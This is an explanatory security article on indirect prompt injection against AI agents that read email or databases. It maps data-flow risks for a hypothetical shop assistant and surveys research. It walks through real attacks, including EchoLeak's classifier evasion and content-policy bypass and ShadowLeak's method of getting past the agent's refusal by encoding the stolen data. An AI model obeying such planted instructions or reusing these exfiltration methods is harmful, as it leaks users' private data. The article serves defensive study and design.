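# Security of AI agents that read email or modify databases but have no dangerous tools

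## How an email or a database record can give an agent orders

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software sends the model text, carries out the action the model requests, and returns the result so that the model can request the next action. Each available action is a *tool*, a function such as searching a mailbox or updating a database row. Businesses can use agents to sort correspondence, look up customers and keep records current. This work exposes the agent to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered. The model may follow an instruction in that content as though its own user had typed it. In an *indirect prompt injection* attack, someone other than the user plants instructions in an email, a database field or other content that the agent will read.

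An agent that can run code or make payments is obviously dangerous under these conditions. An agent that only reads email and edits a few records is safer, but it can still leak its user's private data, mislead its user or corrupt those records.

An online shop's support staff might use such an assistant. It can read the support mailbox and a database of 10,000 customers. It can also update support tickets, the running records of customers' questions and complaints, which customers see on the shop's website. It has no tools to send email, make payments, delete data or run code.

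### One request through the loop

An employee asks the assistant to summarise today's tickets. The software first assembles the model's *context*, all the text the model sees at one step: a system message in which the shop's developers describe the assistant's job, a list of the tools, and the employee's request. The model replies with a sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the structure of the reply shows whether it is an answer for the user or a request to call a tool. Here the model requests a search for tickets with today's date. The model cannot run the search itself, so the surrounding software runs it, though it could also refuse.

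Suppose the search returns forty tickets. The software appends their text to the context and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, explains that the new prompt contains the entire old prompt unchanged, followed by the tool's output. With the tickets now in its context, the model outputs the summary next.

Thirty-nine of the forty tickets are ordinary. The other began as an email from someone who has never bought anything from the shop, and one of its sentences is an instruction addressed to the assistant. Before the search ran, every word in the context came from the developers or the employee, but now the same sequence of tokens includes a stranger's words. Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the same layers of the network process all of it, regardless of how much each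 source should be trusted. The model has no separate input for text that it should read but never obey.

A database record can also carry the instruction. If customers can type a delivery note at checkout, an instruction typed there reaches the model whenever the assistant looks up the order. It may also remain in the model's input during later requests, because agent software commonly resends the conversation history with each new question.

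### From a translation trick to a class of attack

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation into French if the passage it was translating told it to write something else. He then added a long warning to the prompt that the passage might contain tricks and that the model must keep translating regardless, but the model still followed the instruction in the passage. A day after the first examples appeared, the software developer Simon Willison named the exploit in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat the familiar attacks on web software but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

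In Goodside's examples the attack text went straight into the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker doesn't need direct access to the prompt if the application fetches web pages, documents or mail for its user. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection for such attacks. Some of the delivery methods they describe are passive, meaning the attacker plants text on a page and waits for a search to retrieve it. Email is active, because the attacker can send the text directly to the system that will process it, for example by writing to a shop's public support address.

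The team built mock applications on GPT-4 with tools to read and send email, read an address book and store notes, and it also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat. The planted instructions steered the models, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the session. In one test, the instructions only told the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and the model came up with the small talk and pretexts on its own. In another, the model saved part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read those notes, which restarted the attack. Tickets in the shop could preserve an attack in the same way, since the assistant both writes and reads them.

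These demonstrations used models from early 2023, and newer models resist crude attempts far better. However, models still receive data and instructions as the same kind of input, which is the problem Greshake and colleagues identified.

### What role labels do inside a model

The obvious remedy is to label the text, and agent software already does this by marking each stretch of the context with a role, usually *system*, *user*, *assistant* (the model's own earlier output) or *tool*. Developers train models to rank these roles, so that an instruction from the user takes priority over one in a tool result. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's work on this ranking, known as the instruction hierarchy, in *IH-Challenge* and concede that robust behaviour is difficult to train. One reason is that a model can learn the shortcut of refusing too much.

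Developers can also put delimiters around outside text, or add warnings like the one Goodside tried. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary". Delimiters and warnings are part of the model's input, so they make some outputs less likely but don't rule them out the way a permission check in ordinary software would.

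Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, set out to measure what the labels do inside a model. The difficulty is that in normal conversations text with a user label also sounds like a user, so a classifier trained on such conversations would learn both signals at once. They therefore took neutral passages from the web and wrapped each one in five different role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. On the model's internal activations they trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to predict which tag surrounded each token. The words were identical across the five copies, so the probe could learn only the trace that the tag leaves. For a token *t* with internal state *h*ₜ, the probe gives a score that the paper calls Userness:

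Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

This is the probability, on the probe's estimate, that the model represents the token as user text.

The researchers then tested four models on 200 real conversations. They put the users' text inside tool tags, where a command in a malicious email would appear. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, depending on the model, though it should have dropped to around zero if the tags governed the model's internal representation. The matching score for tool text never passed 20%. The models represent text that sounds like a user in nearly the same way as text that carries the user's tag.

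A further experiment linked this measure to behaviour. The researchers wrote 212 templates, each containing the same command to upload a secret file. The templates differed in format and in how they described the speaker, and some labelled the text as coming from the user. In each of 1,000 trials, an agent summarising a web page encountered one of these templates on the page. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

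This is a correlation, and a template that raises Userness might also influence the model in some other way, although the relationship held after the researchers controlled for the role each template declared. Their evidence on style is closer to a causal test. They forged passages in the style of a model's own reasoning, then had another model reword them to remove that style but keep the argument. After the rewording, attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

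The four probed models were of modest size, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A companion essay by the same researchers, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), adds that leading closed models can now mostly withstand the forged-reasoning attack. Gupta and Tembey partly checked newer systems by adapting the role measure to two open models. This time it scored how far injected text resembled *system* text, and they tested how well it distinguished attacks from harmless prompts. They used AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 amounts to guessing. On Qwen3.6 the role measure reached 0.82 for attacks that worked and 0.63 for attacks that failed. On Gemma 4 the gap was slight, 0.80 against 0.76. A measure of how far the model's attention moves off the user's task detected successful attacks better on both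 models. Role confusion is therefore probably one part of the mechanism, and may not be the largest.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can follow injections even when their hidden states show that one is present. The study trained probes on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect from a model's state just before it replied whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The probes achieved AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on attacks and tasks absent from their training. The study also examined 634 turns in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection on one small model, Qwen3-8B. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

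That finding is in tension with Ye and colleagues' view that the failure is one of perception. The two findings may be compatible, since Ye and colleagues scored the injected words, while Dong and colleagues read the model's state at the start of its reply. A model could carry a signal that something in an email is wrong and still represent the command in it as the user's. Under either explanation, the "tool" label on the fortieth ticket does not determine whether the shop's assistant follows the ticket's instructions.

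### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on the language that programs use to query databases. A vulnerable program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the data early and add a command of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and passes the value separately, so the database engine never interprets the value as an instruction.

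In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model that would accept instructions and data separately. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of these models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regards the analogy between prompt injection and SQL injection as a hazard, because people who know SQL injection tend to expect an equivalent fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database engine carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. Parameterised queries enforce this existing distinction. Inside a language model, however, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to prefer real instructions and marking out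 the data are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

That is a judgement about current models, and he words it as a likelihood. Researchers are working on designs that would build in the separation, such as typed regions of context or blocks of data that a model cannot execute. Meanwhile, the shop can follow every rule of database security and still be exposed. Parameterised queries stop a malicious email from breaking the ticket search, but they don't affect how the model treats the email's text once the search adds it to the model's context.

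### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to an older problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at a commercial computing service. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. It would also write debugging output to any file the user named. A user who had learned the billing file's name asked for the output to go there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using.

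The stranger who sent the fortieth ticket is in that user's position. They cannot log in to the support mailbox or query the customer database, but the assistant can do both because it has the employee's access. If it runs a search that serves the stranger's purpose, the database treats it like any other request from an authorised program.

Hardy proposed tying each permission to the request that needs it, so that the compiler would have tried to open the debugging file with the user's authority and failed. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers should therefore limit what a confused one can do. He cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under a strict reading of this rule, the shop's assistant would lose nearly all its access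 when it opened a stranger's email, which would make it much less useful.

### What "no dangerous tools" means

Saying that an assistant has no dangerous tools means only that none of its tools sends mail, moves money, deletes data or runs code. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also requires that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. The agent's output must be safe too, because an answer can carry private data in an embedded link.

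Each customer record the assistant looks up becomes text in its context, and its output can then reveal that text to an attacker. Even a read operation can leak data if the attacker can observe it, as Greshake and colleagues noted of web searches and page requests, which contain text the model generates. If nothing leaks, the employee may still act on a false summary. Willison later called the combination that allows leaks the *lethal trifecta*: private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel, meaning any effect of the agent's output that an attacker can observe. The shop's assistant has access to private data and reads untrusted content. Its outbound channel is the ticket updates it writes, because a stranger who opens a ticket can read the updates to it on the shop's website.

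## Mapping what the agent reads, who can write it and where its output goes

A reviewer who searched the shop assistant's tool list for email, payments and code execution would probably approve the assistant, because the risk in "update ticket" is only apparent if you ask who reads the tickets. A useful review therefore traces text through the whole system, from the people who can write it to the people who can see what the agent does with it.

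*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and making no assumptions about its resistance to manipulation. In practice, the reviewer draws the map as if the model will obey any instruction it reads. This overstates the danger, since current models often refuse, but the map stays valid when the shop switches to another model.

### The procedure

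1. List every source the agent reads, including search results, attachments and anything the agent itself wrote earlier.
2. For each source, note who can write to it and how secret its contents are.
3. List every place the agent's output goes and who can see it there.
4. Look for any path from a secret source to an outsider that untrusted content could steer.

Who can write to a source matters more than how suspicious its contents look. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so a planted instruction may read like ordinary business correspondence.

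It also helps to map a database field by field, since a company's own database can hold text written by strangers. In ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's AgentForce, the attacker planted instructions in a public web form (Willison, 2026). The form created a sales lead in the customer's database, and the agent read the instructions when an employee asked about that lead.

Outputs need the same care, because actions that look purely internal can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison recounts that opening such a message could load an image from an outside server and leak data.

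For the shop's assistant, the map looks like this:

| Place | Who can write to it | What is private in it | Who can see what the assistant puts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message and tool list | The shop's developers | Little | The assistant can't write here |
| Employee's request | Support staff, and anyone whose text they paste in | Depends on the request | The assistant can't write here |
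| Support mailbox | Anyone who has the address | Customers' letters and order details | The assistant can't write here |
| Customer database, fields filled in by staff | Staff | Account notes, refund history | The assistant can't write here |
| Customer database, fields filled in by customers | Any customer, for example in a delivery note | Names, addresses, phone numbers | The assistant can't write here |
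| Support tickets | Customers, strangers who email the shop, staff and the assistant | Each customer's complaint and the replies | Staff, **the customer or stranger who opened the ticket**, and the assistant in later sessions |
| Search terms | The assistant | Whatever the assistant includes | The shop's own servers |
| Answer on the employee's screen | The assistant | Anything in the context | The employee, and possibly outside servers if the screen loads links or images |

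The dangerous path runs from the customer database through the model's context into a ticket, and from there to the shop's website. The stranger who opened the fortieth ticket could write an instruction in it telling the assistant to look up other customers and add their details to that ticket. The assistant has permission to do both. The website, working as designed, would then show the ticket to the stranger.

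Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated a leak of this kind on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent with access to a user's private repositories copied private information, including the user's salary, into a public pull request (a proposed code change that anyone could read). Invariant Labs stresses that this happens "even with fully trusted tools", so checking each tool for malicious code would not have found the problem.

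### Two rules for reading the map

A full map can be long, but two short rules help pick out the dangerous combinations. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives three conditions under which an attacker can steal data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a rule that Google's Chromium browser project has used since 2019. The Chromium rule lets programmers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, quoted in Willison, 2025).

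| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Exposure to untrusted content" | [A] "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Access | "Access to your private data" | [B] "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| Effect | "The ability to externally communicate" in a way that could serve to steal the data | [C] "An agent can change state or communicate externally" |
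| What follows | With all three, an attacker can steal private data | An agent may have at most two within a session, or must work under supervision |

Meta presents its rule as a stopgap until research allows models to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. If a task needs all three properties within one session, meaning one continuous context, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously. A human must approve its actions, or some other reliable check must validate them.

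Meta's rule and the trifecta have practically the same input condition, but Meta's other two conditions are wider. If the shop had an assistant that read strangers' email and corrected delivery addresses, and no outsider could see anything it wrote, the trifecta would be incomplete because nothing could leak. A planted email could still redirect parcels. Under Meta's rule, this assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. Willison reviewed the rule in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), where he praised this wider coverage and acknowledged that his trifecta covers only data theft.

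*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) broadens the older term, "lethal trifecta", by counting modifying databases and writing to persistent memory as part of its third condition. A reviewer who reads that a product "avoids the lethal trifecta" should check which definition the vendor is using.

### Harmful pairs

Meta's rule permits any two properties, and each pair can still do damage.

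Meta's original diagram marked the overlap between untrusted input [A] and changes of state [C] as "safe". Willison objected that the pair can cause harm even without access to private data or systems [B]. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can write and communicate freely but "not with any systems that matter". Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

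The reply answers the objection, but it leaves the reviewer to decide which systems matter. If the shop cut off the assistant's access to the customer database, the assistant could still read strangers' email and update tickets. A planted instruction might then make it post false payment details on other customers' tickets. On Ayzenberg's reading, the ticket system is also sensitive, so the assistant would still have all three properties, but a reviewer who took [B] to mean only the customer database would have approved it.

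*Untrusted input and private data, [A] and [B].* An assistant that can only answer the employee satisfies both rules, as long as its answers can't leak data through links or images. A planted email could still make its summary false. Meta lists misinformation in the agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes its rule doesn't address.

*Private data and changes of state, [B] and [C].* An agent that reads no untrusted input isn't exposed to injection, but it can still make mistakes with whatever access it has. Deciding whether an input is trusted is also hard, because an attacker can take over a known customer's email account and send messages from it.

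A further gap opens when several agents share the work, because a reviewer who checks each one separately may find nothing wrong. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, addresses this with a check on the whole team. Tools that bring in untrusted text carry the label U, those that expose private data carry P, and those that can alter records or transmit anything carry C. The check then draws an arrow from agent *x* to agent *y* wherever *x* can pass text to *y*, either directly or by writing to something that *y* reads. Let R(U) be the agents that untrusted text can reach along these arrows, R(P) the agents that private data can reach, and F(*a*) the tools that agent *a* can call. The team breaks the Rule of Two if

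∃ *a* ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(*a*) carries C

In words, some agent that can change things lies within reach of both untrusted text and private data.

Alhindi tested this on an invented accounts department of five agents. Only one of them read suppliers' email, and it had no other tools. Each agent kept the Rule of Two, but the team as a whole broke it. The test email contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs the note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and in 7 of those runs the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker, because the invoices had been approved with the old details, but the next payment would have used the false ones. When Alhindi replaced the email-reading agent with an ordinary parser that extracted only fields such as the invoice number and total, the note reached no agent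 in any of 40 runs. The path from the email to the account change follows from the team's design, but the test covered one team, one attack email and one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the rate of 7 in 40 is weak evidence about other systems.

The shop has only one assistant, but its tickets can carry text from one session to another, as a shared ledger did in Alhindi's team. The assistant might summarise a stranger's email in a ticket on Monday and read that summary on Tuesday, in a session that opens no email. If the reviewer counted the summary as the shop's own text, Tuesday's session would appear to lack [A]. Anything the assistant writes after reading untrusted content should therefore count as untrusted too.

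### What it costs to remove a condition

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Without [A], the assistant processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. Without [B], it works with no sensitive data, for instance in a test environment. Without [C], it can write only to trusted recipients, or a human checks each draft before it is sent.

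A support desk loses much more by removing [A] or [B] than by removing [C]. Strangers and customers write most of what the shop's assistant has to read, so it could not do its job without [A]. Without [B], it could explain the returns policy but could not find out where someone's parcel is. To remove [C], the shop can have the assistant draft each ticket update and an employee post it. This is slower, and it depends on employees actually reading the drafts. Meta warns about users who blindly confirm a warning.

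Willison likewise considers the outbound channel generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove, but restricting it has drawbacks. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2026, restricts the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. Dane Stuckey, the company's security chief, said that the mode sacrifices some functionality and is not meant for everyone.

The two properties an agent has can change during a session. Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access but no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The shop could apply the same idea by withdrawing the update tool once the assistant looks up a customer record. That would work for research tasks, but not for answering a customer whose question depends on the record.

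### Why removing spare tools is not enough

Another precaution is to give the agent only the tools its current task needs. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting tool calls caused by injected text, distinguishes two kinds of attack. A *control-flow* attack needs a tool that the user's task does not, as when a request to summarise email ends in a bank transfer, so restricting the tools can stop it. A *data-flow* attack uses only the tools the task needs and changes their arguments, the values the model passes to them. Restricting the tools has no effect on this kind of attack. For example, an agent asked to summarise a document and publish the summary might publish the attacker's text instead.

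Both kinds are possible in the shop. When an employee asks for a summary of today's tickets, the assistant doesn't need the update tool, so software that withheld it for that request would block the leak. If the employee instead asks the assistant to answer today's tickets, the task requires looking up customers and updating tickets. The attack then needs the same calls, with a different customer in the lookup and that customer's address in the reply.

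Alhindi measured how much restricting an agent's tools reduces successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent a task in a simulated workplace and hides an attacker's instruction in the data its tools return. The test used 249 attack cases from the banking and messaging parts of the benchmark, each run three times with GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate was 48% when every tool was available and 7% when the agent could call only the tools that the benchmark's reference solution uses for each task. Every attack that still succeeded used only tools the task needed. About half of them used the payment tool to pay the attacker, which was possible because the permission to pay a bill didn't limit who could be paid.

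The 7% figure makes the restriction look somewhat more effective than it is, because the small model often failed to carry out an attack in full. Alhindi therefore replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack required. Restricting the tools then blocked 73% of attacks, and the remaining 27% succeeded using permitted tools. This result still depends on someone knowing in advance which tools each task will need. A developer who sets permissions before seeing the request would probably allow more tools.

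The restriction may also have made the agent less useful. Without any attack, the restricted agent completed 58% of its tasks and the unrestricted one completed 68%, but with only 37 tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

He and colleagues classify only attacks that work through tool calls and exclude those that merely change the agent's text. A false summary on the employee's screen is therefore neither a control-flow nor a data-flow attack by their definitions, and removing tools does not prevent it.

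### How a planted email gets retrieved

The map marks the whole mailbox as untrusted, but the assistant never reads all of it at once. If it searches 50,000 messages and receives five, a planted email must be among those five to have any effect. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) argues that most earlier studies skipped this step by placing the attack directly in the model's context.

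They studied search by meaning. An *embedding model* turns each document, and each query, into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The search returns the documents closest to the query. An email that contains only instructions for an AI agent is usually about nothing the user asked, and so ranks low. The researchers split the planted text into an *attack fragment*, which holds the instructions, and a short *trigger fragment* placed before it, whose only purpose is to raise its rank. For a query *q*, an embedding model *E* and an attack fragment *D*, they look for the trigger *x* that maximises

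*f*(*x*) = sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* ∥ *D*))

where ∥ joins the two pieces of text and sim is cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The search for *x* starts from random sequences of ten tokens, scores thousands of them, and draws the next batch mostly from the features of the best. It needs only ordinary paid access to the embedding model. With OpenAI's model it cost about $0.21 per target query.

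The team tested this on 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They took 100 queries from each, planted one item per query and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. The planted item never appeared there without a trigger. A trigger of five to ten tokens almost always put it there on seven of the collections, while the harder ones needed around 15 tokens to reach success rates that typically exceeded 80%. The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack failed mainly where many genuine documents already matched the query closely. In the shop, a planted email would therefore be less likely to reach the top results for a question about late parcels than for one about a rarely sold product.

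A second experiment was closer to the shop's situation. It used one employee's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt company's email, with ten questions the employee might ask and one planted email for each. The elaborate method was often unnecessary. In tests with a single GPT-4o agent, an email that simply repeated the user's question before the attack text reached the top five every time for three of the four attack goals, and 56% of the time for the fourth.

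An agent that retrieves a malicious email does not always follow the instructions in it. With optimised triggers, the single GPT-4o agent emailed the user's whole contact list in at least 92% of trials, but it ran malicious code in only 2% to 4%. In a team of agents, the code ran in up to 80% of trials, perhaps because the agent that executed it never saw the suspicious email. The attack most relevant to the shop, forcing the agent to give a chosen answer, succeeded in 2% to 16% of trials. GPT-4o is an old model, so these success rates may not apply to newer ones. The retrieval rates depend mostly on the search system, and larger or newer embedding models were no safer.

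The attacker needs some luck or inside knowledge, because a trigger has to suit the questions that users ask and may fail if it was built for the wrong embedding model. Triggers made with a small Qwen model reached the top five search results only 10% of the time when tested on OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues did not test searches that combine meaning with keywords, or systems that re-rank the results with another model, and either might resist the attack better.

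For many of the shop's requests, however, a malicious email doesn't need to rank well in a search to be read. An assistant that summarises today's tickets searches by date and reads everything that arrived. Chang and colleagues criticise tests in which the user asks about the latest email and it happens to be malicious, but that can happen with this assistant. Ranking protects the shop only when an employee asks something like "what have customers said about the new courier?" and the assistant searches years of mail by meaning. Even then, the planted email remains in the mailbox, and a later question may match it.

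## Finding the ways data can leave without a sending tool

The shop's assistant has no tool for contacting outside servers, but the employee's browser can contact them. If the assistant's answer includes a picture stored on an outside server, the browser sends that server a request for the picture, and the request can carry customer data out of the shop.

Data can leave in a web address. When a program asks a server for a page or a picture, it sends the address, and the part after the domain name can hold almost any text. The server's owner can read that text in the log. An attacker can set up a server and plant an instruction that makes the model write an address on that server ending in, for example, a customer's name and phone number. Any program that requests the address sends the data to the attacker, even if no picture exists there.

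A reviewer can sort outbound channels by who makes the request that leaks the data, because that determines what the victim has to do and who could later find evidence of the leak.

| Who makes the request | What sets it off | What the victim does | Who could find a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's browser or mail program | An image or link in the agent's output | Nothing for an image, one click for a link | The user's employer |
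| The chat application | A preview of a link in the agent's message | Nothing | The chat company |
| The agent provider's servers | A tool that opens web pages or searches the web | Nothing | The provider |
| The attacker | A record, calendar entry or file that the agent has written or made public | Nothing | Whoever runs the shared system |

### Images and links on the user's screen

Chat interfaces usually display a model's output as Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to turn plain text into headings, links or pictures. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) calls leaks through automatically loaded images one of the most common security flaws in applications built on language models. He lists eleven products where he found and reported the flaw, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's NotebookLM. A fix in one version of a product may not reach the others. OpenAI restricted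 which images ChatGPT would load, but the restriction was missing from the mobile apps and later from the Mac app.

A link leaks data only if the user clicks it, but the user may not be able to see the data, because a model can write it in invisible characters. Rehberger describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, discovered in February 2024, that worked this way. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in an ordinary-looking link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

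### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found a no-click attack on the same product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attacker's position from public reports, without reproducing the attack. The attacker was outside the company and could not log in to Copilot or ask it anything, but could send an employee an email. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read but could not send email on its own, much like the shop's assistant.

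Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the team got Copilot to retrieve the planted email for many different questions. They wrote a very long email, assuming the search system would split it into pieces and index each separately. Every piece repeated the instructions under a heading about a different office topic, such as leave or onboarding. The headings served the same purpose as the trigger fragments that Chang and colleagues later computed, and the team did not need to know which embedding model Copilot used. Ravia reports that questions on various topics retrieved the email, but gives no success rate.

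The email then had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The team worded every instruction as if it were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier let the email through.

Once in the context, the instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it could see into a web address. Copilot's software normally removed outside links and images from an answer before displaying it, but it missed those written in a Markdown format that puts the address apart from the link text, like a footnote. Links in this format reached the screen, and clicking one would have sent the information out. Images also got through, and browsers load images without a click.

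The browser still blocked them because of Copilot's *content security policy*, a list of the domains from which a web page allows the browser to load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft's SharePoint and Teams services were. The researchers found a SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address, but only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams function did the same without an invitation. They had the model write an image address that pointed to Teams and contained the attacker's address, which in turn contained the stolen data. When the browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, Microsoft's server requested the attacker's address and sent the data with it.

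The one remaining safeguard was that Copilot names the sources of its answers, so a reference to a strange email might have alerted the employee. But the email asked its recipient not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

EchoLeak was zero-click because the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question about work, without ever opening the email. The data left when the answer appeared on their screen. Anything in the model's context could leak, including the earlier conversation and any document that Copilot had retrieved. The attack is another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

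Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. Aim waited for the fix before publishing its research on 11 June, when Microsoft also issued an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about it.

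The researchers had a working attack on the real product, but there is no known case of a criminal using it. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as not exploited, and a spokesperson told Goldman that Aim's report had allowed the company to act "before our customers were impacted".

### Copilot a year later

On 3 December 2026, Cato Networks, the network security company that the EchoLeak team now belongs to, published three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel. All three start with an email that the victim does not have to open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code,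 had a documented block on outbound traffic, but the block failed. The shop's assistant cannot run code, but data would leave through an image address in its answer in the same way.

Microsoft patched the three attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knows of no affected customers. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

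Microsoft fixed another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, in 2026. The security company Varonis found that the browser requested an image in Copilot's answer before the software that cleans the answer had removed it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, then served as the relay, much as Teams had in EchoLeak. Filtering out dangerous images prevents this kind of leak only if it happens before the browser requests them.

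### Link previews in chat applications

Many people now use agents through Slack, Telegram or similar applications. When a message contains a link, these applications often fetch the page to show its title and a thumbnail. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, an article by the security company PromptArmor, points out that a preview makes the same kind of network request as a click. If an agent's reply contains a link with private data in its address, fetching the preview sends that data to the link's server when the reply arrives, even if the user never clicks.

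The flaw comes from combining an agent with a messaging app that previews links. Previews were harmless when people chose which links to send, and an agent may be safe in a web interface that shows addresses as plain text. PromptArmor found that the popular agent OpenClaw was exposed when people used it through Telegram with the default settings. After previews were turned off in OpenClaw's configuration, the data no longer reached PromptArmor's test server. The article demonstrates the leak but reports no theft. If the shop let its employees query the assistant from Slack, it could create this way for data to leak without changing any of the assistant's tools.

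### ShadowLeak and requests from the provider's servers

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT in which an agent reads sources and writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. In 2025 the security company Radware found that a single email could make the agent leak the contents of an inbox. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which the inbox held a genuine email from a personnel department, with an employee's name and address, and an attacker's email, whose instructions could be hidden as white text on a white background. When the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee, the agent read both messages, then used its browsing tool to open a URL on the researchers' server that included the employee's details.

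In Radware's first attempts, the agent refused to send personal data to an outside address, both when the email plainly instructed it to and when the email presented the transfer as the user's own request. The researchers then worked out which tool the agent used to open pages, partly by reading the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, and named that tool in the email. This worked some of the time. Telling the agent to retry after failures helped, but the agent sometimes opened the address without the data. Finally, the researchers told the agent to encode the data first, claiming this was for security, so that it no longer looked like a name and address. Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

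Radware's explanation, inferred from outside OpenAI's systems, is that the model encoded the data before the request reached the software that carries out tool calls, so any check at that stage received only a meaningless string. The explanation fits the sequence of failures, though, and suggests that a filter looking for names or phone numbers in outgoing requests is easy to evade.

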